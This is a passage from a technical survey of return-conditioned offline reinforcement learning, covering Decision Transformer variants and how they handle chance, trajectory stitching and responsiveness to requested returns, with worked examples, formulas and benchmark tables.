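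ESPER loses little performance when outcomes don't depend on chance. Each trajectory can then have its own cluster, so the cluster's average return is that trajectory's return, and ESPER reduces to Decision Transformer. On the nine running and hopping datasets, ESPER averaged 64.2 and Decision Transformer 62.7.

ESPER's main weakness is the clustering stage, which may fail where the environment's behavior is difficult to learn. Training networks against each other is sensitive to settings, and Paster and colleagues tuned the number of clusters and the balance between the two terms separately for each environment. The same log can also be clustered in many ways, which makes the final performance vary. In the gambling game, agents did worse when their clusters let the other network predict chance outcomes. This supports the theorem, but it also shows that a poor clustering brings back the original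 problem.

Yang and colleagues also argue that ESPER's clusters may still contain information about random rewards, because the adversarial training targets only information about the next state. They add that very different behaviours with the same average return get the same label, so the model may mix them.

### Dichotomy of Control: removing luck from the input

Dichotomy of Control, the method that Yang and colleagues propose instead, doesn't use a return as its input at all. One network summarises the future part of each recorded trajectory as a vector $z$, and the policy learns to predict the recorded actions from $z$ and the history. The vector may contain information about the agent's later actions, but not about chance. Formally, for every step,

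$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;\,z \mid \tau_{<t},s_t,a_t)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};\,z \mid \tau_{<t},s_t,a_t)=0$$

where MI is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. With both set to zero, anyone who knows the history and the current action learns nothing more from $z$ about the next reward or state. This is the condition in the theorem of Paster and colleagues, extended to random rewards.

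In practice, another network uses $z$ to try to distinguish the reward and state that followed from ones drawn at random, and training penalises $z$ to the extent that it helps. An older approach, based on variational autoencoders, limits the total information $z$ contains about the future. The limit covers information about both actions and luck, so a strict limit removes useful information about behaviour and a loose one lets information about luck through.

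To use the trained model, the program does the following:

1. Draw many possible vectors $z$ from a learned distribution for the starting state.
2. Estimate the average return that goes with each, using a value function $V(z)$ trained on the recorded returns.
3. Give the policy the vector with the highest estimate.

Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true average return then equals $V(z)$, assuming that the constraints hold exactly, the log reflects the real environment and every network fits its data perfectly. This guarantee, unlike a guarantee that the request is met every time, also holds for policies without memory, as long as the current state contains everything relevant about the environment.

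The first experiment used the two-action problem, in which no target return helps. After training on 1,000 plays, return conditioning chose the two actions equally often, and so did cloning only the plays that returned 1. Both methods fail for the same reason, since they learn from the same plays, the 18 in every 100 that returned 1. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average return, no matter how rare the better action was in the data.

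The next test was FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways. When 30% of the recorded actions were random, Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, Decision Transformer was hardly better than copying the data, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. On simulated robots with added noise, Dichotomy of Control generally beat Decision Transformer, and its lead was larger on robots that were harder to control, such as the humanoid. The autoencoder approach often did well but needed careful tuning.

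These gains require several extra networks, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method still can't combine good parts of different trajectories into a better one. The operator also can no longer simply enter a target return as a number. The standard procedure always picks the vector with the highest estimated average return. An operator who wanted an average of 12 could change the rule to pick the vector whose estimate is closest to 12, but the policy would still receive only a description of how to behave. The goal would be in the ranking rule outside the policy, as it is in Trajectory Transformer.

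### Repairs since 2023

Štrupl and colleagues note that Schmidhuber's 2019 proposal, which introduced the method, already recommended using expected returns when outcomes depend on chance. People still used the simpler version without averaging in such environments, partly because many of them are only slightly random. Most of the recent fixes go back to some form of expected returns.

*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the target return as an input and adds a critic, a network that learns the mean and spread of the returns that follow each action. The policy is trained to choose actions whose expected return, as estimated by the critic, is close to the target. In the gambling game, an accurate critic would estimate the small gamble's expected return at −2.5, so training would discourage the policy from taking it when the target is 1.

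An opponent in a game causes a similar problem. An agent may have won in the log only because its opponent played badly. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) therefore replaces each return with an estimate of what the agent would get if, from that point on, it played as well as possible and its opponent did as much damage as possible. The target is then a return that the agent can secure against strong play, but the method ignores chances that a weak opponent offers. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) adapts the approach to games that also have random transitions, where its value estimates have to stay stable despite the randomness.

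*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) changes the return labels one step at a time, starting from the end of the episode. The last action keeps its own reward as its label. The action before it is labeled with the return from taking that action and then the best last action in the data. After enough passes, each label is the best return the agent could expect after that action, using only actions in the data. Asking for the highest label then has the same effect as taking the maximum in dynamic programming.

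*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) also guides a return-conditioned model with a Q-function, although it mainly argues that such models make too little use of the target they receive. All of these methods except ESPER and Dichotomy of Control make return requests more dependable by estimating the value of individual actions or moves, which Decision Transformer was supposed to make unnecessary.

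### Whether the definition of success is at fault

Russo argues that bad gambles come from a mismatch between what counts as success and what the user cares about, not from conditioning itself. A user who wants a high average return but conditions on "the return was exactly 1" or "the return was above 0.9" has used a substitute for the real objective. The labels described in the previous section, which Russo calls "faithful", avoid this mismatch because each episode is labeled a success with a probability equal to its scaled return.

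To compare a substitute with faithful labels, Russo derives a formula for the gain in true expected return when the conditioned policy chooses one action and the old policy makes all the later choices:

$$\frac{\text{gain with the substitute}}{\text{gain with faithful labels}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}}\;\times\;\mathrm{Corr}_{a\sim\beta}\big(A(s,a),\,\tilde A(s,a)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the action-influence from the previous section, $A$ is the advantage, and the symbols with a tilde are the same quantities for the substitute. The square root is large when the substitute separates the actions more sharply than the true objective does. The correlation, taken over the behaviour policy's actions, is high when the same actions are good under both objectives.

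When the choice is between a sure 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of 1, the average return in the log is 0.5. Faithful labels would lead the agent to take the sure payment 90% of the time, raising the average by 0.32. Conditioning on a return of exactly 1 separates the actions 1.25 times as sharply but ranks them in the wrong order, so the correlation is −1. The formula then gives a change of −1.25 × 0.32 = −0.4, which is the drop from 0.5 to 0.1.

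A substitute label can also work better than a faithful one. *Return thresholding* counts an episode as a success if its return exceeds some threshold, and filtered cloning works similarly. Russo illustrates this with 100 slot-machine arms that pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but usually pay close to 0 or close to 1. The other arm averages 0.9 and nearly always pays close to that. The behaviour policy picks arms at random and averages 0.504.

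The table gives approximate results when each of the 99 ordinary arms has a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, whose spread is in the middle of Russo's range, and the special arm has a Beta(18, 2) distribution.

| What counts as success | Success rate, special arm | Success rate, ordinary arm | How often the new policy picks the special arm | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful labels | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
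| Return above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Return above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 works better than faithful labels because the special arm nearly always passes it and the ordinary arms usually don't. At 0.99, the ordinary arms pass more often than the special arm because their rewards vary so much, so the new policy does worse than random choice. Raising the target therefore improves performance at first and then reduces it, even if the network fits the data perfectly and the log contains plenty of examples.

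Russo's argument explains some failures better than others. In the problem that no target could solve, every return is 0 or 1, so "the return was 1" is a faithful label. Conditioning improves the average return from 0.18 to 0.5. The average stops at 0.5 because the behaviour policy took the better action only a tenth of the time, and one round of conditioning raises that share only fivefold, to half. Conditioning has the right objective here, but it keeps the agent too close to its data.

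The argument also supports conditioning as a way to improve a policy, which is a weaker claim than that an agent will do what the operator asks. In the gambling game, an operator can still ask for a return of 1 and get an average of −0.17.

### Training again on new data

One remedy for too much caution is to let the new policy gather data and condition again, which works when there is a single goal. In the problem above, the agent would take the better action 50% of the time after one round, 90% after two and 99% after three. In the gambling game, an agent asked for a return of 1 in every round would reduce its gambling from 33% of the time to 20% and then to 11%.

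Upside-down reinforcement learning usually trains for many goals together, and repeated training can fail in that setting. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two end states, left and right, and an action for each. Each action leads to its own side with probability $\alpha$ and to the other side otherwise, and requests are split evenly between the two sides. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the best policy always chooses the action for the requested side and succeeds 60% of the time.

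Suppose that the agent starts with this perfect policy. It gathers episodes, labels each one with the side where it actually ended and trains on the result. Of the episodes that ended on the left, 60% came from choosing left, and 40% came from choosing right and slipping. The new policy therefore chooses left only 60% of the time when asked for left. Its success rate is

$$0.6\times 0.6 + 0.4\times 0.4 = 0.52$$

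and stays there in every later round. An agent that starts by choosing at random improves from 50% to the same 52%. Simulations with 10,000 new episodes per round confirmed both results. Neither more data nor more rounds would help, whereas standard reinforcement learning, with the request treated as part of the state, would find the best policy.

Relabelling causes the loss by discarding the original request. When the agent aims right but slips left, the episode becomes an example of how to reach the left. Štrupl and colleagues prove that this prevents convergence to the best policy whenever, one step before the end, two goals require different actions but every action has some chance of reaching either goal. As with the pooled pharmacy and laundry trips in the previous section, only the difference in outcomes separates the goals, and it shrinks as the environment becomes more random.

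The loss shrinks quickly as the environment becomes more predictable. In the same example, the agent ends up succeeding 82% of the time when 90% is possible, and about 98% when 99% is possible. This helps to explain why the method has worked on robots and games despite the theorem. It also fits the previous section's result that adding a little randomness to a deterministic environment does little harm after any fixed number of rounds.

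In the same 2025 paper, Štrupl and colleagues prove that the result still holds in two cases when the rounds continue indefinitely. In the first, training episodes can start from every state and request that matters for the proof. In the second, the deterministic environment has only one best policy for those states and requests. For both cases, they bound how far performance can fall below the best possible, given how far the environment is from deterministic. It is still unknown whether the result holds in general.

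There is a general proof for a modified procedure that mixes some random action into the policy after each round. This procedure closely resembles Online Decision Transformer, a version of Decision Transformer that keeps training on its own new episodes and rewards varied behaviour. The proofs assume a finite number of states and perfect learning, and do not extend to environments where chance has a large effect.

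## Combining pieces of experience, and why value functions come back

Return-conditioned models have trouble even in deterministic environments. A log can contain every step of an excellent trip, but with the steps spread across different records. Value-based methods can often combine these steps into the full trip, but return-conditioned models usually can't, and most attempts to help them have reintroduced a learned estimate of value.

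### Two trips through one junction

Suppose the result of every action in the hospital is certain, and the log contains two kinds of trip that cross at a junction.

| Trip | Before the junction | After the junction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Depot to junction, 3 minutes | Junction to a dead end, 2 minutes | −5 |
| B | Laundry to junction, 4 minutes | Junction to office, 2 minutes | 14 |

A robot at the depot could follow trip A to the junction and then trip B to the office. It would arrive after five minutes with a return of 15, which is better than either recorded trip. Combining parts of different trajectories is called *stitching*.

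Dynamic programming combines the trips by working backwards. At the junction, turning towards the office leads to a return-to-go of 18, and turning towards the dead end leads to −2. The junction's value is the better of these, 18, so the depot, three minutes away, has a value of 15. The calculation keeps one value for each place, so it doesn't matter that the numbers came from different trips.

Return labels describe whole trips, and the only label at the depot is −5. A robot given a target of −5 drives to the junction, where its target has risen to −2, and then turns into the dead end. If the operator enters 15, the ideal model's action is undefined, because no trip from the depot returned 15. A real network will still output some action. If the unfamiliar target has no effect and the network outputs the action the staff always took at the depot, the robot will reach the junction with a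 target of 18, which matches the turn towards the office.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this possibility with a simulated point moving around a wall. As on the hospital map, some recorded paths led away from the start without reaching the goal, and others crossed those paths and reached it. A small network that received only the current state and the target did almost as well as value-based methods. Decision Transformer, which also receives the path so far, failed completely. Every recorded path from that start had continued past the turn toward the goal.

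When the researchers added a third group of paths, which left the start in a different direction, the small network failed too. It had succeeded earlier because the recorded behaviour at the start happened to lead to the right place, not because the target had guided it.

### When the log would have to be enormous

A larger log might eventually include the whole trip by accident, but the amount of data needed can be very large. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a deterministic example in which each episode lasts $H$ steps and begins with a choice between two rooms. In each room, one action gives a reward and keeps the agent there, while the other leads to a place with no further rewards. The reward is 1 in the good room and 0.5 in the poor room. The agent that produced the log chose the rewarded action a tenth of the time in the good room and half the time in the poor one.

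Collecting a total of $k$ takes $k$ paying actions in a row in the good room, which happens with a probability of roughly $0.1^k$. In the poor room it takes $2k$ of them, with a probability of roughly $0.5^{2k}$, or $0.25^k$. The odds that a total of $k$ came from the poor room are therefore about

$$\frac{0.25^k}{0.1^k} = 2.5^k$$

to one. Asking for more makes the ideal model more likely to enter the wrong room, until the target passes $H/2$, which is more than the poor room can pay. But the log contains such a total in at most one episode in $10^{H/2}$. For episodes of 20 steps, that is one in ten billion.

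Dynamic programming needs only one example of each action in each of the four states, eight in all. The rarest is the rewarded action in the good room, which the recorded agent took on a tenth of its visits there. From these examples, dynamic programming can compute that the agent should enter the good room and keep choosing that action, even though the recorded agent never did so for a whole episode.

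The example assumes that the model learns exact frequencies, but a neural network might generalise from low returns to high ones. In a second experiment, Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded random walks on a plane with a goal in the middle. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, a walk that reached it usually spent longer in the ring than in the area inside it, so hardly any walk had a positive return. The return-conditioned networks never learned to achieve one. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, they did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning, a value-based method.

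### AntMaze

AntMaze poses the same problem with a four-legged robot that is harder to control. The robot gets a reward only at the goal. *Reinformer* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the logs for the medium mazes contain no complete trip from the start to the goal. A robot that learns from them has to combine parts of failed trips, but every failed trip has a return of 0, whether it covered a useful part of the route or went nowhere.

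Janner and colleagues report the following scores, where 100 means reaching the goal every time. The two larger mazes each have two datasets, called "play" and "diverse". The last column shows results for Trajectory Transformer with a Q-function guiding its beam search.

| Maze | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer | Implicit Q-learning | Trajectory Transformer with Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
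| Small | 54.6 | 59.2 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Medium, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.2 | 93.3 |
| Medium, diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 66.7 |
| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 60.0 |

Decision Transformer does about as well as plain cloning in the small maze and never reaches the goal in the others. Each of Trajectory Transformer's scores comes from only 15 runs, so the difference between 66.7 and 60.0 is a single run, but the gap between it and Decision Transformer is far too large to be due to chance.

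The Q-function in the last column comes from implicit Q-learning, which learned it by a form of dynamic programming, so the Q-function joined the failed trips together. The sequence model contributed too, since the combination beat implicit Q-learning alone on all five datasets. Janner and colleagues suggest that errors in a Q-function do less harm when it guides a search than when it directly determines a policy.

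### Four ways to choose a better target

*Relabel the log.* Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first learn a value function with conservative Q-learning. They then go through each trajectory from its end to its beginning and compute new labels:

$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\big(R_t,\ \hat V(s_t)\big)$$

The label rises wherever the learned value $\hat V$ is higher than the recorded return from that point on. Conservative Q-learning's estimates are designed to be low, so an estimate above the recorded return suggests that the recorded trip could have gone better. An ordinary Decision Transformer then trains on the new labels.

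On the hospital map, leaving the depot for the junction now has the label 15 instead of −5, while the turn into the dead end keeps its −2. A robot given a target of 15 would drive to the junction and arrive with a target of 18. But no sequence in the relabelled log starts at the depot and has a target of 18 at the junction, so one turn matches the network's target and the other matches its history.

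Relabelling helped most where stitching matters. In the largest maze of a simpler benchmark, where a point has to reach a goal, it raised Decision Transformer's score from 2.3 to 31.0, compared with 49.6 for conservative Q-learning. Yamagata and colleagues also removed progressively more of the best trajectories from a hopping robot's dataset. Decision Transformer never beat the best remaining trajectory. The relabelled version beat it once a large share had been removed, and conservative Q-learning beat it in almost every case.

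The new labels are only as accurate as the value function. On one walking task where all the reward came at the end, conservative Q-learning overestimated the values, and relabelling with them lowered the score from 51.6 to 29.6.

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (Wu, Wang and Hamaya, 2023) varies how much recent history the model uses. For each of several history lengths, the model estimates the highest return that followed that stretch of history in the log, then acts using the length with the highest estimate. At the junction, a history that includes the depot leads only to a return of −2, but the junction alone can lead to 18. The model therefore drops the depot from its input and turns towards the office.

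Wu and colleagues estimate a maximum using *expectile regression*, which penalises errors unequally. They penalise an estimate that is too low 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate close to the best recorded return. On six running and hopping datasets, their model averaged 63.4, compared with 52.5 for Decision Transformer and 66.7 for implicit Q-learning.

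On one hopping dataset, Elastic Decision Transformer scored 89.0 with an adaptive history length, compared with 67.6 for a fixed history of 20 steps and 62.6 for 5 steps, so shortening the history alone would not have been enough. But when Zhuang and colleagues ran it on the two medium AntMaze datasets, it scored 0 on both.

Reinformer, proposed by Zhuang and colleagues, sets a new target return at every step instead of subtracting rewards from an earlier target. It uses the current state to predict the highest return-to-go that the log supports, again by expectile regression, and then predicts the action that goes with that return. On the map, it would predict −5 at the depot and follow trip A, then predict 18 at the junction and switch to trip B.

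On the medium AntMaze datasets, Reinformer scored 13.2 and 10.6, above Decision Transformer's 0.8 and 0.5 but far below implicit Q-learning's 78.5 and 83.5. Reinformer did better in the mazes with a moving point, where its total over three mazes was 190, compared with 139 for implicit Q-learning.

Reinformer can switch to a better trip only when it happens to reach one, because it can't plan a way there. Suppose the log also contains a trip that leaves the depot by another door and wanders for 18 minutes before arriving, for a return of 2. The best recorded return from the depot is now 2, so Reinformer follows that trip and never gets to the junction.

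*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) analyses both situations and presents a method, R²CSL, in two versions. The simpler version, like Reinformer, uses the best return-to-go recorded from each state as the target. In a deterministic environment, this policy is provably at least as good as any policy that starts with a return from the log and subtracts each reward as it is received, and it needs an amount of data of the same order.

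The second version adds the backward relabelling described in the previous section. Each pass allows one more switch between recorded trips. For episodes of $H$ steps in a deterministic environment, $H-1$ passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only actions in the data. In the hospital example, the first pass would raise the label for driving to the junction to 15, well above the wandering trip's 2.

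The paper's experiments test the simpler version. On a point maze laid out like the hospital map, it stitched successfully if its estimate was close enough to the maximum. The estimate had to be closer when fewer trips reached the goal. When 10% of trips reached it, a setting of 0.95 worked and 0.85 did not, while at 1% the setting had to be 0.99. The paper also compares expectile regression with *quantile regression*, which penalises the size of an error rather than its square. If half the trips at the junction have a return-to-go of 18 and half have −2, the 0.99 expectile is 17.8, which no trip had, whereas the 0.99 quantile is exactly 18.

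On the medium AntMaze datasets, R²CSL scored between 0.2 and 3.4. With an added policy-learning component that uses a Q-function, it scored about 50 on the one medium dataset with a reported result. The guarantee for repeated relabelling may well hold in such a maze, but these experiments don't test it.

Choosing the best recorded return also brings back the problem of luck, because that return may come from a gamble that usually loses. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* acknowledges that its method can fail badly when outcomes are random and calls this an open problem.

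### Actions that nobody recorded

Stitching reorders recorded actions but doesn't produce new ones. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, show the difference with a task that has one state and a reward of $1 - a^2$ for action $a$. The best action is 0, but the log contains only actions with an absolute value above 0.5. Decision Transformer stayed near the recorded actions, and predicting a better target did not help.

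Their solution is to train a critic, here a Q-function, and use it after Decision Transformer has proposed an action. The program repeatedly moves the action a little in the direction that raises the critic's estimate:

$$a^{i+1} = a^i + \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s, a^i)$$

It then carries out whichever of these actions has the highest estimate. In the one-state task, this method found actions close to 0. Adding it to Reinformer improved the score in every environment tested except the largest point maze. Lin and colleagues train the critic only on the recorded data, because errors would build up if it also learned from actions it had adjusted.

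### Whether scale is enough

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, 2024) argues that standard supervised training gives no reason to expect a model to stitch, meaning to behave well for pairs of start and goal that never occurred together in training, even with unlimited data and a very large model. For example, a model that has learned to get from the depot to the junction and from the laundry to the office has never trained on the pair "depot, office". A form of data augmentation over time did enable supervised methods to complete tasks that their training data had not shown from start to finish.

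Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, found more encouraging results for scale. They compared two ways of learning a critic. *Monte Carlo* methods learn from what actually followed in each trajectory, which is also the source of return labels. *Temporal-difference* methods learn partly from their own estimate for the next state, which is how deep reinforcement learning usually approximates dynamic programming.

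In one test, an agent learned to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, the temporal-difference method succeeded almost every time, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, even the temporal-difference method failed on every attempt. Agents often moved one box too early and ended up in arrangements they had never seen in training.

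In the other test, one of the three boxes was already in place throughout training, and the agent later had to move all three. Most of the methods, including Monte Carlo ones, did nearly as well as in training. A larger critic narrowed the remaining gap for both kinds of method, and network size mattered more than which kind was used.

This result is good evidence that stitching doesn't require dynamic programming, but weak evidence about Decision Transformer. The study included no return-conditioned policy, and every agent chose its actions with a critic and collected its own data, up to 500 million steps. If the result carries over to offline data, a large enough critic might not need temporal-difference learning, but the agent would still use a critic.

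A longer context window doesn't solve the problem either. Decision Transformer failed on the easy version of the point task because of its longer history, and Elastic Decision Transformer did better by discarding some of the history.

### What the value function changes

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums up this research as gradually restoring parts that sequence modelling had left out, including value relabelling, stitching and the choice of a target return. Once a learned value sets the target, the system again has one part that evaluates outcomes and another that acts, as a factored agent does.

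One can reply that the policy hasn't changed, since Yamagata and colleagues use their Q-function only to relabel the log and then train Decision Transformer exactly as before. The network still learns to predict recorded actions, so it stays close to the behaviour in the log. It also avoids much of the instability that comes from training a policy against a changing value estimate. R²CSL goes further and presents its relabelling as an alternative to dynamic programming, since each pass uses only numbers saved from the previous one.

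The reply is right about how the policy learns, but it matters more which part of the method determines that one route is better than another. On the hospital map, the policy heads for the junction because a value estimate raised the label for doing so. The claim about dynamic programming is also hard to accept for repeated relabelling, because value iteration, the standard form of dynamic programming, likewise computes each new set of values from the previous one and takes the maximum over the possible next steps.

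Relabelling also changes which returns an operator can request. In the original log of 100 trips, the ten that got lost in the corridor had a return of 2. With accurate values, entering the corridor is labelled 12 on all ten, because a robot can still achieve 12 from there. No action at the depot is then labelled 2, so the training data has no examples for a request of 2 there. Relabelling makes the input better at obtaining high returns but removes some of the lower settings. Reinformer leaves the operator no setting, because the network sets the target.

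The added value function evaluates outcomes by the reward in the log, and replacing it is harder in some designs than in others. If the night staff want the robot to avoid a ward, Q-learning Decision Transformer needs a new value function, new labels and a newly trained policy. Trajectory Transformer with a Q-function needs new rewards and a new Q-function, but it can keep its sequence model because the search combines the model with the Q-function only when the robot acts.

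## Does behaviour follow the requested return?

Most of the scores in earlier sections come from a single high target return per task, so a model could have reached them without using the target. Testing whether behaviour follows the target requires a sweep, in which the experimenter runs one trained model with many different targets and compares each requested return with the return achieved.

### How to read the plot

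For each target return, the experimenter runs several episodes and plots their average return against the target, usually with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The model is responsive if the achieved return changes with the target, and calibrated if the points lie on the diagonal. It extrapolates if the points keep rising past the best return in the data.

A flat line means that the model behaves the same way whatever the target. An S-curve, which is flat at both ends, means that the model responds to the target only over a middle range. It produces the worst behaviour it can for targets below that range and the best it can for targets above it.

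Averages can make control look more precise than it is. Suppose the hospital robot is asked for a return of 13.5 and takes the corridor on half its trips and the courtyard on the other half. Every trip returns either 12 or 15, but the average is 13.5, so the point lies on the diagonal.

### Near-perfect lines and flat ones

Srivastava and colleagues made an early plot of this kind for LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing game. Over 100 episodes per target, the requested and achieved returns correlated at about 0.98. By the end of training the agent was learning mostly from its best episodes, so it must have retained from earlier training how to do badly on request. Some of their other agents did not retain this ability and failed to produce very low returns when told to. Correlation measures how consistently achieved returns rise with requested ones, not whether they match, since an agent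 that always achieved half the target would have a correlation of 1.

Chen and colleagues reported that target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they plotted. The two matched almost perfectly on Pong and on two simulated robots, the running HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker. On Seaquest, setting the target above the best return in the data could make Decision Transformer exceed that return. This is real extrapolation, but it started from a low level of play, as the model was far worse at Seaquest than a professional player.

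Later tests were less favourable. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) found that Decision Transformer achieved about the same return for every target on one dataset for the four-legged ant robot. They also tracked the return-to-go, which should reach zero at the end of an episode if the robot has collected exactly the requested return. Instead, it fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero for every target, so the robot kept earning reward at the same pace after it had met the request. In 2026, *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* reported that Decision Transformer and several of its variants hardly responded to the target in HalfCheetah, one of the tasks where the achieved return had matched the target almost perfectly in 2021.

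### How far the results agree

These studies used different data and targets. The table shows each study's result for Decision Transformer in HalfCheetah. The last three rows are for the D4RL datasets for that robot, which are named after the policies that produced them.

| | Chen and colleagues | Tanaka and colleagues | *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | A wide range | Seven, spread over the middle 90% of each dataset's returns | Every 100 points from about −280 to 12,135, for all three datasets |
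| Measure | Plot of averages | Average absolute error | Root mean squared error |
| Training history | Near-perfect match | 7.2 | 30.9 |
| Half-trained | Not plotted | 36.9 | 29.2 |
| Mixed | Not plotted | 17.0 | 19.8 |

The two columns of numbers use different scales. For Tanaka and colleagues, 0 is the lowest of the seven targets and 100 the highest, so a model that always returned 50 would have an error of 28.6. In the last column, 100 is an expert's return, and the error is

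$$M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\text{achieved}_j - \text{target}_j\big)^2}$$

With targets spread evenly from 0 to 100, no flat line can bring this error below about 29.

The two later studies agree on the half-trained data: both found errors about as large as they would be if the achieved return did not change with the requested return. The returns in this dataset are close together, so the network has few examples of other returns, and even an ideal model would have little basis for responding to the request.

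The choice of targets explains much of the apparent contradiction on the training-history data. Decision Transformer's best score on this dataset is about 37. A model that matched every target up to 37 and scored 37 on every higher one would still have an error of about 29, because most of the targets in the last column are above 37. A model that scored 37 whatever the target would have an error of about 32. The reported error of 30.9 lies between the two, so it hardly shows whether the model follows its target or ignores it. The small error that Tanaka and colleagues found inside the range of the data is better evidence, and it supports the 2021 plot.

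On the mixed data, an error of 19.8 rules out the model scoring the same for every target. If it scored 43, like the half-trained policy, for every target below 65, and 87, near the expert's level, for every target above 65, the error would be about 18.5. The closeness of the two errors doesn't prove that the model behaves this way, but it is what one would expect if the requested return selected between two recorded policies.

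The Pong results are harder to reconcile. Tanaka and colleagues used the same 1% sample of recorded play as the 2021 paper and found an error of 20.4. Part of the gap may come from measuring error for single episodes, since an agent that overshoots in one game and undershoots in the next can have a large absolute error even if its average return matches the target. They also ran only ten games per target. On Seaquest, the error was 42.5 for targets within the range of the data, so the agent was inaccurate there even though it occasionally succeeded above the best recorded return.

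Varied data therefore helps, but it isn't sufficient. The ant's line was flat even though its training-history dataset contained many different returns. The network made little use of the label that distinguished them. Chance was the main problem in the gambling game, but not here, because these simulated robots are nearly deterministic.

### Why a network can ignore its target

Suppose the training data come from two policies, one that makes a robot run slowly and one that makes it run fast. After a few steps, the robot's recent speeds and movements show which policy is acting. The return-to-go also indicates the policy, but by then it adds little, so the network can predict the next action almost as well without it. Chen and colleagues suggested that recent history helps Decision Transformer identify the acting policy. This ability may also lead the network to neglect the target return.

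In the logged data, history and return nearly always agree because one policy produced both. They conflict when an operator requests a low return from a robot that has been running fast, a case that hardly ever appears in training. A network that relies on history will keep the robot running fast. The target should have most influence at the start of an episode, when no history conflicts with it. This would explain why the ant's return-to-go fell so steadily past zero.

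The transformer's design may add to the problem. At each layer, *attention* averages the tokens in the sequence using weights that sum to one, so more weight on states and actions leaves less for returns. Tanaka and colleagues examined the first attention layer of a model trained on the ant data and found that most of the weight went to state tokens and very little to return tokens. This evidence is indirect, because a token with a small weight can still affect the output, and later layers can recover information that received little weight in the first.

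*Decision ConvFormer* (2023) tests this more directly by replacing one kind of input with zeros while the trained model is running. On data from a half-trained hopping robot, zeroing the returns lowered Decision Transformer's score only slightly. The paper's own model, which replaces attention with a filter over the current and previous steps, lost more than 40% of its score. Some of that loss could have occurred because a zero may also function as a request for a very low return, which the model then followed. Either way, Decision Transformer made little use of the return input, unlike the paper's model.

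Benchmarks would not have revealed this. *Decision ConvFormer* tried six target returns for each of the running and hopping tasks, up to 20 times the usual target, and reported the best score.

### Asking for more than the data contain

A model that ignores increases in the target beyond the best recorded return can avoid a collapse in performance. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied targets above that return and sketched three possible outcomes. Ideally, the achieved return keeps matching the target. It could also peak near the best recorded return and then collapse, or level off there. They considered the ideal outcome hard or impossible to achieve with poor data, and aimed for the plateau.

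As the target return increased, Decision Transformer's performance levelled off on all three datasets for a walking robot. The performance of the small network from *RvS*, which receives only the current state and the target, levelled off on two of them. On the third, the training-history data, most trajectories have low returns, and the network's performance fell quickly once the target was too high.

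Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer was robust to unfamiliar returns because its attention could skip the return token. To test this, they combined each return and state into a single token, so that the network could not attend to one without the other. This change made the model follow the requested return closely within the range of the training data, but its performance fell quickly when the requested return was above that range.

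Their remedy keeps the return input but trains the model so that performance levels off when the requested return exceeds the highest in the data. Training samples high-return trajectories more often. For the best trajectories, it also raises the return labels above that highest return while leaving the recorded actions unchanged. In the hospital example, courtyard trips would appear with labels such as 17 or 25 as well as 15, so a robot asked for more than 15 would take the courtyard and still earn 15. Averaged over the running, hopping and walking tasks, this improved the small network by 18% and Decision Transformer by 8%, without searching for a good target.

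A model can respond more to the requested return without being less robust. When *Decision ConvFormer* raised the target return above those in the data on a hopping task and a small maze, its filter-based model was more robust than Decision Transformer, even though it depended more on the return input.

### Taking the return out of the sequence

Decision Transformer receives a return-to-go for every recent step, but most of these values may be unnecessary. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that consecutive returns-to-go differ only by the reward received between them, so the list is equivalent to the latest return-to-go plus the past rewards. Only the latest return-to-go concerns the future, and the past rewards add no useful information if past observations and actions already contain everything relevant about the present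 situation.

Their model gives the transformer only states and actions. The latest return-to-go enters at the end, where it rescales and shifts the vector $h$ from which the network predicts the action:

$$h' = \gamma(R_t)\odot \text{norm}(h) + \beta(R_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned functions of the return. Every prediction passes through this step, so the return's influence no longer depends on how much attention weight a return token receives relative to other tokens.

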